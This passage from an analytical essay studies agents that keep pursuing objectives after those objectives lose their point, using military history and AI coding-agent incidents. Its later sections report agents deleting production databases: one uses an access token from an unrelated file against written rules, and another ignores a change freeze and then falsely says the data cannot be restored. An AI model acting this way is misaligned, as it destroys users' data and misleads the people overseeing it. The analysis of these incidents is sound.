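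The measure compares only proportions, which is a weakness. If the scores fell to 0.3 for stealth and 0.1 for speed, the match would still be 1, so the robot would give no alert even though the route had become worse in both respects.

Shaikh and Goodrich showed 50 online participants still images of a robot stopping to ask for advice. It stopped at regular intervals, when its route no longer matched the person's preferences, or when it found a route that went around the obstacles a different way. Participants rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked, and how likely they were to recommend the new route, on scales from 1 (most favourable) to 5 (least favourable).

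The average satisfaction score (lower is better) was 2.87 for timed stops and 1.81 for stops at a new kind of route. For stops at a mismatch, Shaikh and Goodrich state an average of 1.82, but the scores they list average 2.01. Participants clearly preferred both of these kinds of stop to timed stops. But one of the three timed stops scored 2.04, and at that stop participants tended to favour the new route. They may have objected more to pointless interruptions than to timed ones.

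The experiment measured people's opinions about pictures, so it cannot show whether the alerts would improve a mission. It also concerns how a robot should travel, not whether the trip still serves its purpose. An alert of this kind might have flagged the supply run through the village if the designers had included the villagers' safety among the robot's objectives. It would not have detected the convoy's diversion, because the system treats the destination as fixed.

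### Which human failings a machine might share

Many of Shattuck's officers did not use the written purpose they were given, so giving robots a statement of intent may not be enough either. Unlike a commander, a designer can make a program compare every new report with the reason for its task. But this would not supply the tactical knowledge that some officers lacked, or settle what "delay" means. If the purpose describes only one way of carrying out the operation, the comparison could even encourage the robot to keep to that method.

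Some causes of persistence in humans need not affect machines. The pilots of Flight 1420 had been awake for more than 16 hours, and fatigue narrows attention and slows thinking. A robot does not get tired, and it has no reputation to protect by defending an earlier decision. But designers can still introduce similar pressures, for example by rewarding a robot for finishing on schedule or, as with o4-mini, by having a language model play a character with a personal stake in the outcome.

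If most needless risks end without harm, a program that learns only from the results of its missions will tend to underestimate the danger, as Berman and Dismukes think pilots do. To prevent this, its training would have to include rare failures or penalize needless risks even when they cause no harm.

Machines could also miss a change when the evidence for it arrives a little at a time, as the crew of Flight 1420 did. Suppose the bridge robots think there is a 20 per cent chance that the convoy has been diverted. They then see four independent signs, such as mines on the approach road, each three times as likely if the convoy has been diverted as if it has not. Any one sign would raise the probability only to about 43 per cent, but all four together raise it to about 95 per cent, above the 90 per cent threshold for leaving. A robot that judged each sign separately against its original estimate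 would stay. A program can easily combine the signs, provided its designer has specified that all four are evidence of where the convoy is going.

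## Military cases: objectives pursued after they had lost their point

In war, news that an objective has lost its point may arrive late, be mistaken for an enemy trick, or reach someone who can't act on it. In five of the cases below, which run from 1815 to 2009, people fought for an objective that no longer served its purpose or that a senior officer had already judged unnecessary. In the sixth, officers changed their plan on the spot, and the new plan worked.

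The cases show who had which information and what they did with it. In some, a unit persists with its objective on its own, while in others its headquarters keeps it on that objective, a distinction that doesn't arise in experiments with single agents.

### Grouchy's march to Wavre

On 16 June 1815, Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Ligny, in present-day Belgium. The Prussians escaped northwards, and Napoleon wasted the next morning before organizing a pursuit. He then led his main force against the Duke of Wellington's Anglo-allied army and ordered Marshal Emmanuel de Grouchy to follow the Prussians with about 33,000 men and find out whether they meant to join Wellington. Grouchy knew the purpose of the pursuit, since he wrote to Napoleon that night that if most of the Prussians were heading for the town of Wavre, he would follow them to keep them apart from Wellington.

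By the time Grouchy's infantry set out on 18 June, the first Prussian corps was already marching west towards Waterloo. Around midday he heard heavy gunfire from that direction. General Gérard, one of his corps commanders, urged him to march towards it. Grouchy replied that his orders were to follow the Prussians, and went on to Wavre. A Prussian rearguard of roughly 20,000 men under General Thielmann fought him there until the next day. Grouchy won, with about 2,500 casualties on each side, but three other Prussian corps had reached Waterloo and helped Wellington destroy Napoleon's army.

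Grouchy and Napoleon could communicate only by riders, who took hours. At 10 a.m. on the 18th, Napoleon's chief of staff ordered Grouchy to Wavre but also asked him to move closer to the main army. At about 1 p.m., with Prussian troops in sight, the chief of staff wrote again, telling him to come at once. That message arrived around early evening, when Grouchy was fighting at Wavre and could no longer reach Waterloo in time.

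Napoleon later blamed Grouchy for the defeat at Waterloo. Grouchy's critics argue that he could at least have delayed the Prussian columns by threatening them from behind. His defenders reply that he was some 20 kilometres from the battle, with wet tracks and a river in between, and that headquarters had named Wavre as his destination that morning. Others put most of the blame on Napoleon for starting the pursuit so late.

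At midday Napoleon still needed someone to keep the Prussians away from Wellington, but the assumption that following them would achieve this had failed, much as the convoy's diversion undid the assumption behind holding the bridge. Grouchy's attack still had some value because it held Thielmann's corps at Wavre, but Thielmann gained more. He lost the town but achieved his purpose in defending it, which was to keep 33,000 French soldiers away from the decisive battle.

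### Onoda on Lubang

In December 1944, the Japanese army sent Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the small Philippine island of Lubang. His orders were to hamper an American attack, destroy the airstrip and pier, and never surrender or take his own life. American troops landed two months later, and Onoda retreated into the hills with three other soldiers. Japan surrendered in August 1945, which ended any military purpose the orders had.

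News of the surrender reached the four men repeatedly. Islanders left a leaflet telling them the war was over. Aircraft dropped a printed surrender order from the Japanese general who had commanded in the Philippines and, in 1952, letters and photographs from the men's families. Onoda examined these messages and decided they were enemy tricks. One of his companions gave himself up in 1950, and the other two died in clashes in 1954 and 1972.

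In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and tried to persuade him to come home. Onoda said he would stop only if a superior officer ordered him to. After Suzuki returned to Japan, the authorities located Onoda's former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. In March Taniguchi flew to Lubang and read out an order ending Onoda's duties, and Onoda laid down his weapons. By then he and his companions had killed as many as 30 islanders.

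In the formal theory's terms, Onoda had an irrelevance condition and paid attention to it, but he discounted almost all the evidence that it had been met. Suppose he initially saw a 5 per cent chance that the war was over. If he thought the enemy very likely to forge leaflets, he might judge a leaflet 90 per cent as likely to appear during the war as after it. Ten independent leaflets would then raise his estimate only to about 13 per cent. If he had judged each leaflet half as likely to appear during the war as after it, the same ten would have raised his estimate to about 98 per cent. Sending more messages of the same kind is therefore a poor way to convince an agent that expects forgeries.

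Onoda had some reason to be suspicious, since an agent that obeys every recall it receives is easy to deceive, and authenticating recall orders is a separate design problem. But he would accept a recall only through the chain of command of an army that had ceased to exist, so his government had to find a retired officer to recall him as if the army were still there.

Some people doubt that Onoda was simply mistaken. Shin Ikeda, who ghostwrote his memoir, later published a book disputing the heroic version of the story. Other Japanese soldiers stayed in hiding after the war because they feared execution or felt bound by honour never to surrender. If Onoda had similar motives, better evidence might not have persuaded him to surrender, and the case would be closer to displacement, in which holding out had become an aim in itself. His prompt obedience to Taniguchi is evidence against this, but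 it isn't conclusive.

### Peleliu: the landing

Peleliu is a coral island about six miles long in the Palau group, roughly 500 miles east of the Philippines. In 1944 it had a good Japanese airfield. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Strategic Situation* quotes two reasons that Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the central Pacific, gave for taking it: to remove a threat to General Douglas MacArthur's flank as he advanced on the southern Philippines, and to gain a base for supporting that advance. Planners expected a short and relatively easy campaign, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peleliu*.

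Admiral William Halsey, who had overall command of the operation, had doubted its value since May. *STALEMATE II and the Philippines Campaign* explains that he thought the Palaus were not worth what it would take to capture them. His doubts grew in September, when his carrier aircraft attacked Japanese bases in the central Philippines. In three days they flew 2,400 sorties and claimed to have destroyed about 200 enemy planes while losing nine. On 13 September, two days before the Marines were due to land, Halsey recommended cancelling the operation and giving its troops to MacArthur for an early invasion of the Philippines.

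Nimitz accepted part of this advice. He decided that the landings on Peleliu and neighbouring Angaur had to go ahead because of commitments already made. He forwarded Halsey's proposal to drop the second phase, an attack on the islands of Yap and Ulithi, to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services. They asked whether MacArthur could invade Leyte, in the central Philippines, two months early if he received the army corps intended for that phase. MacArthur was on a ship keeping radio silence, so his staff answered yes for him without his knowledge. The Joint Chiefs approved the change within 90 minutes of receiving the reply.

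The staff officers knew what MacArthur wanted well enough to change his plan while he was out of contact, which is what commander's intent is supposed to make possible. The same exchange of messages led to a bold revision of one part of the campaign but left another part unchanged.

Nimitz had some reason to treat the two phases differently. The Peleliu force was almost at its destination, and MacArthur's troops were to land on the island of Morotai, on his other flank, on the same day. Turning back would have disrupted other people's plans, the kind of loss Tewari's stability price represents. But "commitments already made" can also describe effort that nobody can recover, and it is unclear from the phrase alone how much of each Nimitz had in mind.

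Historians still disagree about whether the landing was necessary. U.S. Marine Corps historians point out that MacArthur, Nimitz and the Joint Chiefs thought so at the time, and that the Palaus were too far from American bases for aircraft or ships to neutralize them permanently. The official history calls the question "unproductive speculation". Halsey argued that the Philippines were so weakly defended that MacArthur didn't need the protection the landing would provide.

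### Peleliu: the ridges

Major General William Rupertus, who commanded the 1st Marine Division, told his men to expect a tough but quick fight. In *Bloody Beaches*, Gayle, who commanded a battalion in the battle, puts the division's first-day losses at 1,111, including 209 dead. The Marines took the airfield on the second day, but most of the Japanese defences were in the steep coral ridges to its north, where the garrison had about 500 caves, tunnels and firing positions.

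The Japanese had changed their own aim months earlier. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo had concluded that Japan could no longer hold the Palaus, and he ordered the garrison to delay the Americans and kill as many as possible. Every costly assault on the ridges therefore served this aim, even when the Marines gained ground.

At first, the Marines had a strong reason to attack. The Japanese on the ridges could see the beaches and the airfield and direct fire onto both. Gayle argues that the Americans had to advance quickly, because anyone who stayed in place would be an easy target for hidden guns. The airfield would also have been a poor base while the enemy overlooked it.

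Even so, the attack was soon failing. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, the 1st Marines, the regiment that had done the heaviest fighting in the first week, had made only minor gains by the evening of 20 September. The next day Major General Roy Geiger, Rupertus's superior, visited the regiment and decided to replace it with Army troops, which Rupertus had not wanted. Geiger kept the same objective.

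The original reasons for taking the ridges weakened as the weeks passed. American aircraft were using the airfield before the end of September, and MacArthur landed on Leyte on 20 October. Fighting on Peleliu continued until 27 November, more than five weeks after the landing it was meant to protect. More than 1,500 Americans died there and on the adjoining islet of Ngesebus. The Americans could have surrounded the remaining Japanese and waited, but the Japanese could still have raided the airfield, and containing them would have tied up troops for an unknown period.

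### Koh Tang

On 12 May 1975, Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the SS *Mayaguez*, and its crew. Three days later, US Marines landed on the island of Koh Tang to rescue the crew, who American commanders believed were there. The Cambodians had moved the crew away the day before. American pilots had seen a boat heading for the mainland with what looked like Westerners aboard, but commanders could not be sure who they were or whether all the crew had gone.

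The Marines expected light opposition and met more than 100 well-armed defenders. Higher estimates of the enemy's strength had not reached the officers who planned the landing. A few hours into the fighting, the Cambodians released the whole crew, who reached an American destroyer in a fishing boat.

The rescue then had no purpose left, and Washington ordered its forces to stop offensive operations and withdraw. Helicopters carrying a second wave of Marines to the island turned back in response. Lieutenant Colonel Randall Austin, who commanded the Marines on Koh Tang, insisted that he needed reinforcements to keep the enemy from overrunning his men before they could leave. The helicopters turned round again and landed about 100 more Marines. The last Americans to get out left after dark. Three Marines remained behind, and the Cambodians later executed them.

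The order to withdraw made sense because the rescue had become pointless, but it almost stopped the reinforcements that made a withdrawal possible. Austin had a new purpose, getting his men out, and he was best placed to know what it required. From a distance, though, landing more troops on the island at that point would look like subgoal drift.

HistoryNet puts American deaths at 41, more than the number of crew members. Most of them, 23 Air Force personnel, died in an accidental helicopter crash during the operation rather than in the fighting on the island. Hughes (2016) notes that people generally regarded the operation as a success at the time, but that a more sober review shows it nearly ended in disaster.

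In an account by the U.S. Department of War, the historian Christopher Lamb blames unchallenged false assumptions. He argues that questioning the commander's intent in light of the difficulties would have exposed them quickly, but that there was little such discussion. Rescuing the crew may not have been the only intent, however. Communist forces had taken Phnom Penh and Saigon the month before, and President Ford's government also wanted to show that the United States would still fight. An attack could serve that aim even if the crew were elsewhere. If headquarters doesn't state its second reason for an order, a subordinate who learns that the first no longer holds can't tell whether to stop.

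### Combat Outpost Keating

Combat Outpost Keating was a small American base in Nuristan, in eastern Afghanistan. It was surrounded by high ground, which made it hard to defend. According to the executive summary of the Army's investigation, which appears in Long War Journal's *Army releases report on battle at Combat Outpost Keating*, the Army established the outpost in 2006 as a base for a provincial reconstruction team, a unit that supports local government and development. By 2009, the outpost had lost that purpose because it had too few soldiers, with too little reach beyond the walls, to work with the local population.

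The investigators found that the mission had "devolved into one of base defense". By then the base served mainly to house the soldiers defending it. Military Times' *Action taken in COP Keating attack* (2013) reports that the investigators also found "no tactical or strategic value" in holding the ground by mid-2009.

Commanders had already recognized this and planned to close the outpost in July or August. They postponed the closure when the aircraft and other transport needed to remove supplies went to support a large operation at Barg-e Matal, another settlement in the region. Surveillance equipment that could have helped the soldiers at Keating also went to that operation and to the search for a missing soldier. Because everyone expected the outpost to close soon, nobody improved its defences enough.

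The enemy used the delay to study the base. Its fighters attacked about 47 times in five months, three times as often as they had attacked the previous unit, and learned where the generators, barracks and heavy weapons were. Most of these attacks were short and small, even when intelligence reports had warned of large forces, so the Americans came to think such reports were exaggerated. On 3 October 2009, about 300 fighters attacked from the surrounding heights and broke into the compound. Eight American soldiers died and 22 were wounded. The survivors regained control with air support, and investigators estimated that about 150 attackers died. The Americans left within days, after destroying what remained of the camp on 6 October.

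The soldiers' persistence had little to do with this. The investigation found that their mission was unclear to them but that they understood the need to protect and engage with the population. Unlike some of Shattuck's officers, who had a written purpose and failed to use it, the soldiers at Keating understood a purpose but lacked the means to pursue it and the authority to close the base. According to the Arizona Daily Star, investigators recommended letters of admonition or reprimand for four officers.

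The finding that the ground had no value is open to some dispute. Long War Journal points out that leaving Keating and other remote outposts gave the Taliban uncontested control of several rural districts. That would be a reason to hold the area with enough troops to influence it, but the garrison at Keating could barely protect itself. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *COP Keating investigation findings released* (2010) includes the lesson that commanders must keep assessing the value and vulnerability of each outpost. Commanders had assessed Keating's value correctly, but they kept the garrison there for months afterwards.

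### Utah Beach

At Utah Beach, an order also stopped fitting the situation, but the officers changed it and kept its purpose. On 6 June 1944, the US 4th Infantry Division was to land at two points on the Normandy coast, cross the flooded ground behind the beach by a few narrow causeways, and join the paratroops who had landed inland during the night. Each assault section had its own task on its own part of the beach.

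The first wave came ashore about 2,000 yards too far south. *The Seaborne Assault*, the relevant part of the Army's history, says a single cause is difficult to identify. One of the vessels guiding the boats had fouled its propeller on a buoy, another had sunk, and a third had turned back to bring in tanks. That left one vessel to guide the first waves in a strong current while smoke hid the shore.

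Brigadier General Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the division's assistant commander, had volunteered to coordinate the first attack and landed with the troops. When he realized they were in the wrong place, he went forward to find the causeways. He then returned to the beach and agreed with the two battalion commanders to attack the enemy positions in front of them and go on to the original objective. His famous line that they would start the war from right there may be a legend, and *Utah Beach, 6 June 1944* (Rickard, 2009) calls it alleged.

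The new plan kept the essential parts of the old one. One battalion moved north and inland along the causeway it had originally been meant to use, another went south, and a third took the road directly ahead. The engineers had orders to clear 50-yard gaps through the obstacles, but landing craft were bunching dangerously at the first gap and there were fewer obstacles than expected, so they cleared the entire beach in an hour. By nightfall, the 8th Infantry, the regiment that had landed first, had reached its objectives for the day.

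This local replanning had side effects. Vehicles were supposed to use two causeways, but enemy guns made one unusable, so nearly all of them crowded onto the other. Some infantry had to wade two miles through the floods, and one regiment crossed the rear of another. The division's other two regiments didn't reach their objectives that day. When a unit drops part of its original task, somebody also has to notice whether that part still needs doing. The southern battalion, for example, bypassed a lock that controlled part of the flooding. A company of the 8th Infantry was supposed to capture it, and an engineer company took it later.

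Roosevelt was lucky as well as sensible. The defences where the troops landed were weaker than those they had planned to attack, and the water had fewer obstacles. Against stronger defences, the same decision might have led to many deaths, and historians might now criticize him for not moving the landing back to the planned beach. But unlike the bridge robots, he knew what the landing was for, could inspect the causeways himself, and could speak directly to the officers whose plans depended on his.

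In another part of the operation, the plan continued on schedule after one of its assumptions had failed. Gliders carrying artillery for the paratroops were due at 9 p.m. in an area where there were still German troops. Colonel Edson Raff, leading a small force from the beach, attacked twice to clear it and failed both times. Although Raff knew the area was unsafe, the gliders arrived on time, and many came down on or near the German positions, with high casualties.

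### Who kept the objective alive

The table compares the five cases in which an objective had lost its point, or a senior officer thought it had.

| Case | Who knew or suspected | Contact with headquarters | Who kept the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavre | Gérard at midday, Napoleon by 1 p.m. | Riders, taking hours | Grouchy, after headquarters had also named Wavre |
| Lubang | The Japanese government and almost everyone else | None that Onoda trusted | Onoda |
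| Peleliu landing | Halsey | Working | Nimitz |
| Koh Tang landing | The Cambodians, with clues from American pilots | Working | Commanders away from the island |
| Keating | The American chain of command | Working | The same chain of command, by delaying closure |

Only Onoda clearly persisted against the wishes of his own side. Grouchy could have interpreted his orders more freely, but headquarters understood the situation as he did until early afternoon. In the other three cases, superiors kept the objective and the unit below them had to carry it out. Even with perfect radios and a perfect understanding of Nimitz's intent, the Marines in the landing craft off Peleliu would still have landed.

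A working link is therefore most useful when one end has information that the other lacks and is willing to act on. It would have helped Grouchy, who needed Napoleon's 1 p.m. message immediately. It did help Austin, who used it to correct a harmful order. It could have added little at Keating, because headquarters already knew that the outpost had lost its value. If a machine guarding the base had correctly reported that its task no longer served a purpose, its commanders would have learned nothing new, since they had decided the same thing months before.

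At both Peleliu and Keating, commanders began to treat the objective as less important and moved resources away before they moved the troops. On the second day of the battle for Peleliu, Halsey ordered the capture of Ulithi with whatever forces were available. The only uncommitted force was a regimental combat team held in reserve for Peleliu and Angaur. By 17 September, Gayle writes, the attack along the western side of the ridges badly needed more men, and neither the division nor the corps had any in reserve. At Keating, the transport that would have emptied the base went to a more urgent operation, and the plan to close the base discouraged people from strengthening it.

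Each of these transfers can look reasonable, since a commander should give resources to the objectives that matter most. Together they leave a unit defending an unimportant objective without enough resources to hold it. A brigade might do the same to the robots at the bridge if it stopped sending them ammunition once the convoy had gone to the ford, but had no spare vehicle to carry the withdrawal order through the jamming. An objective that has lost its value may briefly need more support so that the unit there can get out.

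### What hindsight distorts

What happened next is a poor basis for judging these commanders, and Halsey's advice to skip Peleliu is the clearest example. It looks wise in view of the losses there, but it rested partly on his mistaken belief that Japanese resistance was about to collapse. The Leyte campaign, which he helped to bring forward, lasted until the end of December and killed about 3,500 Americans. When Nimitz had to decide, the invasion fleet was already close to Peleliu. Halsey's recommendation was confident, but he had opposed the operation for months and was relying on a few days of air raids.

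The judgement about Keating depends less on hindsight, because commanders had decided to close the outpost before the attack. But the Army investigated the attack in such detail because eight soldiers died. If the transport had been available in July, the outpost would probably have closed with little attention and would not appear in a list like this one.

The Americans had also planned to attack the strong garrison on Yap in October 1944, but they dropped the plan when it no longer seemed necessary. This may be the best example in the Peleliu story of abandoning an objective in time, and it is much less famous because no battle followed. Collections of military disasters leave out most cases of this kind, along with those in which a unit held a position that seemed useless but later turned out to matter. They are therefore likely to make persistence look more foolish than it usually is.

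### When stopping is dangerous

Formal models of commitment usually let an agent drop a goal by no longer pursuing it, but in these military cases stopping was difficult or risky. At Koh Tang and Keating, leaving was a separate operation that required helicopters, covering fire and time. On Peleliu, the first troops ashore could hardly have stopped under the ridges without exposing themselves to the guns above. Onoda could have walked out of the hills at any time, but he would have expected to be taken prisoner.

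The danger of stopping also changes as an operation goes on. Suppose that pursuing a pointless objective would lose 15 units of value, turning back before the landing would lose 2, and withdrawing under fire would lose 20. An agent that learns before the landing that the objective is pointless should turn back, but one that learns this an hour after landing should keep fighting until it can leave more safely. An observer who saw only the second agent might conclude that it had fallen into subgoal drift. To judge correctly, the observer would have to know whether the agent was still trying to win the objective or only trying to get away.

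The best time to check whether an objective still serves its purpose is therefore just before a step that is hard to reverse. Nimitz had this chance on 13 September and chose deliberately. At Koh Tang, that time was before the first helicopters landed, when the pilots' sighting had already cast doubt on where the crew were. For the bridge robots, it would be before they first fired, when they could still leave along the farm track.

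Commanders may find it easier to abandon machines than people. Nimitz could not have left a division of Marines on a beach, but a brigade could abandon a group of robots and lose only the equipment and whatever the enemy learned from capturing it. That would remove one reason for continuing a pointless fight. It would also make it easier for the brigade to leave without ending the fight. Armed robots that had lost contact would then keep defending the bridge and sending their supply vehicles through the village.

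## What deployed and field-tested systems have shown

Few records of autonomous machines compare with the orders and investigations that historians can use to study military disasters. Public accounts of autonomous military systems are mostly press releases and short news reports announcing a successful test. Software agents that damaged the systems they were working on are documented in much more detail, because their users have often published what happened.

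### Drones that lost contact in tests

DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). Its software lets a group of drones keep working together when they lose their radio links and satellite navigation. Before CODE, according to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact with its operators went back to the last mission they had programmed.

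DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. A human commander set the objectives, and the drones then had to operate for long periods without communications or satellite navigation. They divided the tasks, searched for targets, and engaged both planned targets and others that appeared during the mission. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real drones and up to 14 simulated ones flew four runs against varied virtual targets, threats and countermeasures, and DARPA reports that the drones achieved their objectives.

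The drones could replan their routes, division of work and response to new threats. DARPA says they "retained mission plan intent" without live human direction. But neither account mentions an event that made an objective pointless, so a drone that knew why it was attacking a target would have produced the same result as one that simply kept attacking.

Better local replanning could prolong a pointless mission. A drone that can only fly its programmed route may have to abort its mission when it meets a new air-defence battery, whereas CODE drones might find a way past it.

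DARPA could have tested whether the drones noticed when their orders no longer served a purpose, and this would have needed little extra equipment because most of the threats were virtual. For example, the drones could have been ordered to destroy a missile launcher because it threatened a friendly convoy. While communications were down, the testers could have made the simulated convoy turn back within view of the drones' sensors. In other runs, the convoy would have kept coming, to show whether the drones abandoned targets too readily.

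### Drones and swarms since 2025

More recent machines have taken on harder tasks. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) reported that Anduril, one manufacturer, planned to fly its version semi-autonomously from the start. In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that such aircraft had flown in formation for the first time. Controlled by Shield AI's Hivemind program, they also carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range.

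Other tests have given machines some choice over targets. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that picked its own target and bombed it, but relied on a map a person had drawn. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA experiment in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

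Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems, according to *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026). Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight trials of a system that lets one operator control several drones working together.

None of these accounts describes a test in which a mission's purpose changed partway through, and none documents subgoal drift in a military system. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because an army has good reasons not to publish them and might also fail to recognize them. For example, if a drone attacks a target that no longer matters, its records may show a successful mission.

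### The wrong list

Fuller records exist for civilian software agents. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases and lists them in a *state file*. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, says he put the new site in the same set-up as an existing online course platform, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

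Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began recreating everything. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so the agent could use it for comparison.

The agent replaced the current state file with the old one. It then stopped removing items individually and switched to a Terraform command that deletes everything listed in the state file, explaining that this would be "cleaner and simpler". The old file listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform's network, its automatic backups and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The command would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates if the file had listed nothing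 else. Amazon eventually found a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored the data about 24 hours after the deletion.

Neither the agent nor Grigorev checked the items the command would delete against the duplicates the agent had found. Grigorev saw the agent announce its new method and let it continue because the explanation sounded logical, but he had not noticed that the agent had replaced the file. He blames himself for relying on the agent too much.

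Fortune (2026) identifies a set-up mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. In Grigorev's account, that mistake created the duplicates, but the clean-up became dangerous only after the agent received the missing file, which was one of the steps that led to the deletion. Readers of Fortune's shorter version might wrongly conclude that the agent just needed the file.

### Nine seconds

Two months later, on 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a separate area for testing changes, when it found that some login details did not match.

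The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command. The volume contained the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them.

The agent had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane says written rules also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands that nobody had requested. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

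Crane and Railway disagree on other points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular tasks or environments, and that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though he concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. He also says that Railway kept separate off-site backups and has since recovered all the data. Both sides agree that the token gave the agent far more access than the token's original use required.

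Abdelwahab partly blames the agent's interpretation of its task, which he says "can drift". Railway has an interest in that explanation, as Crane does in blaming his suppliers. The login mismatch did need fixing, so the incident is a case of an agent using harmful means to pursue a legitimate goal.

### An unreliable witness

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and treats its reply as a confession. An earlier incident gives reason to be cautious about such replies. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's programming agent and had told it not to make changes without permission. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

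When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty, and that he could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that the restoration worked. The agent's error about something Lemkin could test is a reason to give little weight to its account of its own motives. A language model can also produce a plausible explanation from the record of what it did, whatever the actual cause. The empty queries may have been the unexpected condition that led to the deletion, but the agent's statement does not establish this.

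Lemkin's freeze on changes was only an instruction, and he found no way to make the software enforce it. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was also using one database for previews, testing and live work, so a mistake during development could destroy real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing separate databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. He also said, according to TechTarget, that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which might explain its false statement about restoring the data.

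### Amazon's disputed outage

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether an agent caused the failure. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business had an outage after engineers let its programming agent, Kiro, make some changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild an environment.

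Amazon blames the outage on user error, saying an engineer's role had the wrong access settings. It says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false."

In its reply, Amazon did not say whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Broad permissions and a poor choice by Kiro could both have contributed, since narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion and a less drastic repair would have been harmless even with broad permissions. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. The public accounts do not include the problem Kiro was trying to solve, so outsiders cannot tell whether its repair was a sensible one that went wrong.

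### What the repairs leave out

After these incidents, the companies and users mostly made deletions harder to carry out or easier to reverse. Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours, and the company extended the delay to the method the agent had used. Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and now tests his backups every day.

These precautions are sensible, but none of them makes an agent compare its next action with the purpose of its task. A company can also restore a database from a backup, while damage on a battlefield is seldom reversible, for example when robots cause an attack on a village.

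### How far incident reports can be trusted

The PocketOS and DataTalks incidents each show a complete sequence, from a small obstacle to a repair that did much more damage than the obstacle. They establish that capable agents can fail in this way during ordinary work. Similar reports have continued with newer models. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test one, and that backups saved only some of the data.

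None of the incidents clearly involves a lapsed purpose, so they resemble the supply run through the village more than the fight at the bridge. This may be because people are less likely to report cases of lapsed purpose. An agent that spends a night improving a feature its company has cancelled wastes some money, but it does not cause an outage or prompt anyone to write about it.

Incident databases can also preserve mistakes from early reports. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written summary, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database carries Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a story about PocketOS that dates the deletion to Friday 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday that year.

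Even an accurate collection of incidents would not show how often failures occur. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker's involvement. Cyera sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem, but a bigger difficulty is that the count comes without the total number of tasks. The rate would be about one in 530 if the cases came from 100,000 tasks, but about one in 53,000 if they came from ten million. The true number of failures is also unknown, because many companies would rather not publicize theirs.

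Uneventful work by agents is rarely reported. One exception is *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an account by the team that built an agent to investigate faults for Amazon's Kiro team. In one case, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes in the middle of the night, and an engineer then decided what to do. Almost 97 per cent of the agent's actions only read information.

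The incidents also don't show whether a person would have done better. People delete the wrong database too, and Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though its statement gives no figures. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks, permissions and misleading conditions, such as a state file that lists the wrong system. It would also have to record how quickly each acted, because a colleague who sees a mistake coming may have time to stop a person but has little chance of stopping an agent that finishes in nine seconds.

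## Intent checks: testing whether a subgoal still serves its purpose

An *intent check* tests during execution whether the current subgoal still serves its purpose. The precautions that companies took after those deletions do not include one. The simplest form monitors the irrelevance condition. Researchers have built several related checks since the 1990s, which differ mainly in what they monitor.

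### Watching the reasons for a choice

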